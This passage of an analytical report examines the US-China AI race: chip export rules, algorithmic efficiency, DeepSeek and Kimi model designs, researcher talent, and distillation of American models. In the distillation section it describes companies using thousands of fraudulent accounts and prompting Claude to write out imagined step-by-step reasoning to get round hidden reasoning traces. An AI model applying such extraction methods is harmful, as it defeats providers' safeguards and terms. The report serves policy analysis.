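The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. The House passed a bill giving BIS the power to control remote access, which it had less reason to do if BIS already had that power. BIS in effect answers this by regulating a chip's shipment according to the chip's expected use, much as it does for goods with military uses. This reasoning is weaker for chips that data centres installed before the rule, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of those deployments "contestable".

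Critics can also object to the procedure. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule (BIS, 2026), and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen this before. Citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS put the 132-page rule into force without prior public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Advance notice could have given Chinese companies time to sign leases and suppliers time to ship chips. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS can still revise the rule.

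Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing attracted RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of approved investment there in the first nine months of 2026, 35% of the national total. In *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, Teoh (2026) reports that bankers said about half of financing deals for upcoming data centres had stopped. That was three days before Washington announced the rule, when banks were already worried about the smuggling investigations and possible new controls. Mustaffa's source, the former project manager, said that up to half the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen".

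That forecast probably overstates the damage. According to the same source, some operators reserved electricity mainly to lock in the price, because the potential profit could exceed the penalty for not using it. The United States is also Malaysia's largest foreign investor, and American companies are exempt from the new country-based requirement. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out. He said projects could struggle to raise money if they rely heavily on Chinese clients or cannot show how they would meet the American requirements.

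## How far can better algorithms replace computing power?

Better algorithms have helped Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier with a tenth or less of the leading American companies' compute, but they are unlikely to put China ahead by themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Chinese companies publish most of their methods, so American companies can apply those methods on far more chips.

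### Measuring efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when reaching a fixed level of ability takes less compute. If a certain score took 10²⁵ training operations last year and takes 4 × 10²⁴ this year, efficiency has risen by a factor of 2.5. A developer's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by this gain, which is how much it would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. The term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because gains from better training data count too.

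To measure efficiency, researchers collect data on models whose training compute and ability they know or can estimate. They either track the least compute used to reach a given ability over time or fit an equation that relates ability to compute and date. Both methods rely on few data points because leading developers rarely disclose their compute.

The best-known older estimate, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) studied the cost of running models rather than training them, tracking how the price of a fixed test score fell among open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a combined ability scale like the ECI and found faster progress. The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research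 Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The most recent, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pooled one estimate for running models with three for training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of the other estimates and adds its author's own guess.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
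|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | about 3× | not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, mainly running models | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

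The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured how quickly the computing power needed to match an earlier model's score fell. That is the relevant rate for a Chinese company following an American one, but it is less informative about how fast anyone can reach a new level of ability.

### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model trained from V3, a month later. Together they became the standard example of getting more capability from less computing power. V3 combined several ways of saving compute and memory.

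DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A small router network scores the subnetworks, called experts, in each layer and sends the token to the best few. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model that used all 671 billion. The larger computation would probably have produced a somewhat better model. V3's chips still had to hold every expert in memory.

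DeepSeek saved memory in a different part of the model, its attention mechanism. A model stores numbers called keys and values for each token it processes. This KV cache grows with the text, and the chip must read it again to generate each new token. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the keys and values, so the cache takes much less memory.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H800 handles these twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and they take half the space. Rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so to limit them DeepSeek scaled numbers in small blocks and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

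For R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding problems. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and the training software compared them:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the spread of the group's scores

Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely. Older methods train a second large model to predict an answer's expected score. DeepSeek used the group's average score instead, which saved the compute and memory that a second model would have needed.

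### What did the $5.6 million pay for?

The often-quoted cost of V3, $5.6 million, is the rental value of the chips for its final training run:

2.788 million H800-hours × $2 per hour ≈ $5.6 million

The figure is plausible for that run. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at six operations per active parameter per token takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the stated chip-hours, the H800s would have had to run at about a third of their rated 16-bit speed, or a sixth of their 8-bit speed, which a well-run cluster might achieve.

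The $5.6 million excludes salaries, data, failed attempts and the experiments that led to the design, as DeepSeek made clear. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as final runs at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, between 9.6% and 22.6%, the whole programme would have used $25 million to $58 million of computing. Spending on final runs alone is a fairer comparison for the $5.6 million than the billions that American companies spend, which many people used. OpenAI's final runs took about $500 million of its $5 billion research compute bill in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and that sum covered several models.

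DeepSeek still used unusually little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, although the o1 figure is a guess.

### What the 2026 models added

The newest Chinese models use the same general design but make it larger and activate a smaller share of it.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
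|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

DeepSeek designed V4 mainly to process long texts with less computation and memory. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model alternates between two kinds of attention. One merges the keys and values of every few tokens into a single entry, then uses only the entries most relevant to the next token. The other merges far more tokens into each entry and uses all the entries. The model also keeps a small window of recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro does 27% as much arithmetic for each new token as its predecessor, V3.2,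 and its cache is 10% as large.

V4 also makes slow links between chips less of a handicap. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips spend much of their time sending tokens to experts on other chips. DeepSeek split the experts into small batches, so that a chip calculates with one batch while data for the next arrives. This made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in tests on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek calculates that V4 Pro needs one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. By that measure, Huawei's 910C needs about 130 gigabytes per second, and each chip in CloudMatrix has 400.

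Even with these savings, pretraining V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens took DeepSeek about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. At the rental prices Denain and Wu use, the run would cost roughly $16 million to $33 million.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model that uses about 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Much of its attention updates a fixed-size running summary, so the memory those layers need doesn't grow with the text. Each layer can also choose which earlier layers to draw on instead of adding them all together. Moonshot says these changes, along with better data and training methods, made K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, released a year earlier. This matches Tadepalli's pooled rate, but it is one company's account of its own work, and it doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

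K3 also stores its weights as 4-bit numbers, according to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). At that precision, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up only about 1.4 terabytes. Rounding a finished model to 4 bits can make it perform worse, so Moonshot trained K3 to tolerate the lower precision from the start of post-training.

Alibaba and Z.ai have moved in the same direction. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that Alibaba passed a trillion parameters in September 2025 with Qwen-3-Max-Preview. That month Alibaba also released Qwen3-Next, which activates 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters and uses fixed-size attention memory in three quarters of its layers. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses the selective attention that DeepSeek introduced in V3.2.

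### How many months is a compute shortfall worth?

Suppose that American and Chinese developers use equally good methods at all times and increase their training compute at the same rate, but that the Chinese always have less. The Chinese then reach each level of effective compute after a fixed delay:

delay in years = ln(compute shortfall) ÷ ln(compute growth × efficiency growth)

Training compute for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). With Tadepalli's 2.5-fold efficiency growth, effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year, so a sevenfold shortfall equals about nine months of growth. The table shows how much this figure depends on the rate of efficiency growth.

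| Efficiency growth per year | Sevenfold shortfall | Tenfold shortfall | 25-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 11.6 months | 13.7 months | 19.2 months |
| 2.5× | 9.2 months | 10.9 months | 15.3 months |
| 10× | 6.0 months | 7.1 months | 9.9 months |

Faster efficiency growth shortens the delay even when both countries benefit equally, because both get through each level of ability sooner, but it never reduces the delay to zero.

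A tenfold shortfall in compute is a reasonable starting point, since Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months over the three years to December 2025. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, a seven-month lag is equivalent to a 4.4-fold shortfall in effective compute, so Chinese developers must have been getting about 2.3 times as much out of each operation as Americans did. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same lag is equivalent to an almost exactly tenfold shortfall, and Chinese developers had no efficiency advantage. The size of the gap is therefore not enough to determine whether Chinese developers are more efficient.

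DeepSeek V4 Pro allows a rough check of MIRI's range for catching up against a real model. It scored about the same as GPT-5 on the ECI, eight and a half months later. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-5 took about 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times as many as V4's pretraining. A tenfold saving in that time is equivalent to about 26-fold a year, which is within MIRI's range. However, this overstates DeepSeek's saving because it leaves out the compute for V4's reinforcement learning.

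The formula also leaves out the time a follower needs to discover what the leader did, the compute used for experiments, and any help from training on the leader's outputs. It assumes that the shortfall stays constant, which is doubtful because the American companies are still expanding quickly. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Training compute also cannot grow fivefold a year forever when the total power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that pace in both countries, a tenfold shortfall would mean a lag of 15 months instead of 11.

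### Does scarcity make developers more inventive?

A company with few chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently. It may also be more willing to try an unusual design, because a failed run costs it less than it would cost a company training at a much larger scale. The standard examples are multi-head latent attention (MLA) and DeepSeek's form of reinforcement learning.

American companies have good reason to save compute too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so a method that cut its needs by a tenth would save it about $1 billion a quarter. American companies can also run many more experiments than Chinese ones. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

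Prices suggest that any Chinese lead in efficiency is small. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both could solve. Depending on the benchmark, V4 cost anywhere from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. Prices include profit margins, so they measure efficiency imperfectly, but an advantage large enough to offset a tenfold shortage of compute should be easier to see.

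### Who benefits from published methods?

Efficient methods spread quickly. In 2024, the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot adapted Muon for larger models and found that it clearly beat the standard optimiser with the same compute. DeepSeek then used Muon for V4. Moonshot's K2 used an attention design similar to DeepSeek-V3's. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes another developer's series of models, which takes its expert layers from DeepSeek and the dimensions of its smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3.

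American companies can also use better algorithms, and they have more to gain in absolute terms. If both sides adopt a method that doubles efficiency, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. American companies may even benefit more from shared methods at present, because the leading Chinese companies release their weights and detailed reports while OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their methods secret.

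Secrecy gives only limited protection, though. Chinese companies can learn from papers, from researchers who change jobs, and from knowing that something works. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but DeepSeek had a comparable model within months. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But the follower then needs perhaps three more months for a new training run, as Epoch AI notes, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

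### Gains that need scale

Some methods help large training runs more than small ones, which favours whoever has more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements from the literature accounted for a further gain of less than tenfold.

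Much of the missing gain appeared only as training compute grew. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continued, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the Transformer's advantage by about 2.6. Extrapolating to the largest runs, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

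That extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the 88% is uncertain. Both countries adopted the two changes long ago, but if the next big improvement also works best at scale, American companies will get more out of it, even if a Chinese company discovers it.

Finding an algorithmic improvement often takes much less compute than exploiting it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute needed to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Developers could have made half of them with no more than eight H100s. Google's researchers trained the original Transformer on a single machine with eight chips. But finding a better balance between model size and training data required training more than 400 models.

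Barnett's result is good evidence that export controls cannot stop Chinese researchers from having ideas. It is weaker evidence that these researchers can keep up, because it weights minor and major improvements equally. The compute required for innovations that used significant resources has doubled every year. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, says that many ideas that succeed in small models fail in large ones. A company with less compute can test fewer ideas at full size.

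### Cheaper inference

Efficient inference has become more valuable as models reason for longer. A model that writes 100,000 tokens before answering spends most of its time in decode, where memory limits the speed, and Huawei's chips are short of memory. Because V4's cache is ten times smaller, the same memory can hold about ten times as many million-token conversations, not counting the space for the model itself. The saving also applies to reinforcement learning. Better algorithms probably help China most in inference, because they ease the memory shortage, which Chinese factories will take longest to fix.

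However, developers tend to use such savings for larger models. K3 activates more than three times as many parameters per token as K2, which offsets much of the savings from its more efficient design. Moonshot also recommends running K3 on groups of at least 64 connected accelerators. After the launch, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

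### What would efficiency have to achieve for China to lead?

To overtake the United States, China would need an advantage in efficiency larger than its disadvantage in compute. A Chinese developer with a tenth of the compute would need methods more than ten times as efficient as the best American ones. At Tadepalli's rate, that is two and a half years of progress that only the Chinese developer could use. At Epoch AI's faster rate, it is one year.

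China might gradually build a large enough lead in algorithmic efficiency to make up for having less computing power. If efficiency grew fivefold a year in China and 2.5-fold in the United States, China would overcome a tenfold compute gap in about 3.3 years. If the compute gap also grew by 50% a year, it would take eight years. American companies would have to fail to copy the Chinese methods throughout that time, which seems unlikely while Chinese companies publish them.

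A single breakthrough could put China ahead faster, but it would have to improve efficiency more than tenfold at a scale Chinese companies have the compute to reach, and its inventor would have to keep it secret until a finished model was ready. China would then lead until American companies worked out the method and trained their own models. Chinese companies took about four months to do this after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. American companies could then apply the same method with ten times the compute. To stay ahead, China would need either a steady supply of such breakthroughs or a way to turn a lead of a few months into more compute.

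The compute gap would also matter less if extra training compute stopped producing much better models. Chinese developers could then catch up without being more efficient, and the lead would depend on the quality of data and research. There is little sign of this so far, since the best American models improved faster than usual in the autumn of 2026.

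## How much does China's progress depend on learning from American models?

Training on the outputs of American models has probably saved Chinese developers several months, though nobody has measured the effect directly. Researchers at DeepSeek thought losing this source would add three to six months to the gap, and an Anthropic executive's figures imply as much as a year. Copying alone is unlikely to put China ahead. A developer that copies a skill and then improves it through its own research could pass the leader, but that research takes computing power, which China is short of.

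### What a student model can copy

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). A company distilling its own model can show the student the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Outsiders usually get only the text, so they train the student to predict the teacher's words:

loss = average of −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)

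The most useful text to collect from an American model depends on the skill being copied. Ordinary answers teach knowledge and style. Reasoning is harder to copy because American companies usually hide the model's raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. For agent work, the student model needs a transcript of a whole job, including the commands the teacher model ran and how it corrected its mistakes. The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by inventing practice tasks or grading the student's attempts.

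Copying costs less than discovering the same behaviour by reinforcement learning because the student doesn't have to find a successful attempt by chance:

tokens per success = tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose a model succeeds at a coding task once in 1,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each. It will write about 20 million tokens for each success. A teacher model that succeeds half the time will write only about 40,000. The first model can then learn from every token of the teacher's transcript instead of from a single pass-or-fail result.

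DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation in its R1 paper of January 2025. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning and another on examples generated by R1. The first copy solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, and the distilled copy solved 73%. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

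Distillation also does little to replace pretraining. Anthropic has attributed about 45 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies. If each answer averaged 5,000 tokens, the answers would total 225 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V4 Pro. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they would cost about $3.4 million, which is little compared with the rest of a model's development.

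### What American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and using new methods to disguise its requests, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba-affiliated operators of using almost 25,000 more, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October.

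| Company | Claude exchanges alleged | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agent reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agent coding, use of tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agent reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically "safe" answers |

Anthropic says it traced the first three campaigns through internet addresses and details of the requests. It was still watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. SCSP points out that nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts.

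On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six companies of industrial-scale distillation, the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

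Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before most of the 12 existed. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but that would not explain why they included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

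The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 at most seven weeks after Claude Fable 5 came out, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last stages of training.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a training set for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from only about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, far fewer than DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges or Alibaba's 28.8 million. Reuters found this example in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

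### The main reason, or one factor among several?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

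In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said that V3's pretraining data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, but that the company had not added such answers deliberately.

The Chinese officials are right that distillation is common. American companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers also face lawsuits from writers and artists over their own training data. None of this justifies using fraudulent accounts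 or bears on how much distillation helped Chinese developers.

The timing of China's progress casts some doubt on the view that distillation was the main cause. By SCSP's approximate reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the American lead fell from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. Most of the narrowing had already happened by late 2024, and the agencies say the campaigns have run since at least then. But Chinese developers may have been distilling on a large scale earlier, and the lead might have grown more after January 2025 without distillation. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineering has improved and that benchmark scores cannot separate its effect from distillation's.

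OpenAI and Anthropic also have their own interests at stake, since they compete with the companies they accuse. Both strongly supported the government's investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Anthropic supports export controls and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are.

### How many months does it save?

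In internal discussions in October, the DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap would grow from between three and six months to about nine if Chinese developers could no longer distil American models at all. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported the estimate, as relayed by Parekh. The researchers knew their own company's methods well, but the report does not explain how they reached the figure.

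Their forecast of the increase in the gap is more useful than their forecast of its total size, because Kimi K3 was already seven to eight months behind on the ECI by mid-October. A nine-month gap on that index would therefore not show that American companies had stopped distillation.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, gave a higher estimate in July. He put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On those figures, distillation would have saved China three months to a year.

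If effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year, saving three to six months through distillation is equivalent to having 1.9 to 3.5 times as much effective compute. At the same growth rate, the previous section's figures suggest that Chinese developers got about 2.3 times as much out of each operation as American ones. Distillation could therefore account for all of that apparent advantage. If efficiency is growing faster, Chinese developers may have no advantage.

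### Countermeasures since September

Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. According to Chinese researchers cited by The Information, the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The companies also look for large numbers of similar requests from accounts that seem to be working together. In July, Anthropic was already closing millions of accounts a week, according to Chhabra.

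The three agencies also recommend deliberately giving suspected distillers worse answers, but this can harm innocent customers. The Next Web points out that ordinary users the company wrongly suspects would have no way of knowing they were getting worse answers.

Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.5 is the best evidence so far that safeguards against distillation work. The company had planned to release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. The safeguards were partly responsible for the delay, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well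 as models three or four times as large.

Losing chips may delay Chinese developers more than losing the outputs of American models. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

A distiller also needs only one good teacher model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled from GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI released it in September. *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, also from The Information, reports that many Chinese developers turned to Google's models once OpenAI and Anthropic cracked down. The complete cut-off that DeepSeek's researchers imagined would require strong defences at every American company near the frontier.

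### Papers, people and theft

Chinese developers learn from the United States in other ways too. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists practice environments bought for reinforcement learning, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as assistants. MiniMax, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Code to write and check its own software, according to the three agencies. A company that does this gains from better American models even if it never trains on their answers.

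Papers explain methods that worked, but seldom list all the ones that failed. Researchers who change employers can bring knowledge of those failures with them, as Yao Shunyu could when he moved from OpenAI to Tencent in 2025. The law usually lets people use general expertise in a new job, but not take confidential files.

In the best-documented theft, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while working with Chinese start-ups. A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A hacker also got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of employees' discussions, The New York Times reported in 2024. Neither case involved model weights, and OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker had no link to a foreign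 government.

Stolen weights would be much more useful than distilled answers, because the thief would have the whole model, including its hidden reasoning. A thief could copy a model the size of Kimi K3, stored at 4 bits per parameter, in 19 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take 13 days, giving the owner more time to notice it. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, but the security standard it adopted then did not cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company.

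In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security. They thought it would take years of investment to reach the highest level, the only one meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

### Can a follower pass the leader?

The case against heavy dependence is that distillation is slow. A distiller normally has to wait until a model goes on sale, then collect its answers and train on them. If an American company uses a new model internally for two months before selling it, and the distiller needs two more, the copy arrives four months after the company began using the original. At the pace of the past two years, the frontier would move almost five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in that time.

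But a student model can surpass its teacher at particular skills. A developer can ask the teacher for several answers to each question and train the student only on the correct ones. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, four attempts will include a correct answer about 97% of the time, so the student can learn from better work than the teacher usually produces. The student can also learn coding from one American model and mathematics from another. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on about a third of Moonshot's published benchmarks, though it was weaker overall.

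A model can also improve independently on a skill it has copied. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, first learned to imitate human experts, then played against itself until it could beat the best of them. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning made its distilled models much better. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, as in Go or mathematics, and it takes a lot of compute. Distillation lets a Chinese company start closer to the frontier, but the company then has to improve its models through its own trial and error, with fewer chips than its American rivals.

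Relying on distillation may also leave a company less able to do that exploration. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and make developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

Stealing an unreleased model would remove most of the delay. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about two months before any American company put a comparable model on general sale. If a Chinese company had stolen the weights at the start of that period and released them immediately, it would have had the best public model for those two months. But it would only have matched Anthropic's model, and Anthropic would still have had the methods and data behind it and more chips to train the next one.

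## Does China have the researchers to take the lead?

China has enough skilled researchers to compete for the lead in frontier AI. About half the authors at the field's largest conference earned their first degree in China, and slightly more of them now work there than in the United States. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, and when each test takes thousands of chips, having more researchers does little to make up for a shortage.

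Studies of AI talent mostly count researchers by where they trained or where they work. China's chances of overtaking the United States depend more on how many of its researchers can test an idea at close to the scale of a frontier model. That number depends on who has the chips, so conference papers and career records are little help in estimating it.

### Where top researchers train and work

The best-known figures began with MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. It sampled researchers with papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2019 and 2022, and recorded where they worked and where they had taken their first degree, as a rough guide to their country of origin. In 2026 The Economist applied the same method to 600 randomly chosen papers, with almost 4,000 authors in total, from the December 2025 conference. MacroPolo's results in the table come partly from *Have Top Chinese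 AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and partly from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a first degree from China | 29% | nearly 50% | 50% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, share still there | 37% | 58% | 68% |
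| Of those working in the United States, share with a first degree from China | 27% | 38% | 35% |

China gained mainly because more of its graduates stayed in the country. In 2025, graduates who had stayed made up about 34% of all authors. If graduates had stayed at the 2019 rate, the share would have been less than 19%.

The Economist projects that top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028. If the changes from 2022 to 2025 repeated, China's share would be 46% and the United States' 22%. But the projection may be too high, because growth in China's share slowed from 17 points between 2019 and 2022 to nine points between 2022 and 2025.

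Even China's five-point lead in 2025 is uncertain. Co-authors often work in the same country, so a sample of 600 papers gives a less precise estimate than 4,000 unconnected people would. If each paper's authors all worked in the same country, the margin of error on the difference would be between six and seven points. NeurIPS data may also overstate China's strength, as The Economist acknowledges. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while the best American researchers increasingly work for companies that publish little.

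Other counts of papers favour China for similar reasons. China produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 and the United States 7.3%, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, although the country was unknown for 39%. Among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers, the number from the United States fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while the number from China rose from 33 to 41. (Papers with authors in both countries count for both.) These papers are weak evidence about frontier models, because companies working alone produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025 but only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024.

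China's AI researchers are also younger. Digital Science, a data company cited by The Economist, counts more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined. But 47% of those in China are students, compared with about 30% in the West.

American developers employ many people trained in China. The Economist examined 483 contributors to GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15% had at least one Chinese degree. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's superintelligence lab described half as from China.

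### DeepSeek's home-grown team

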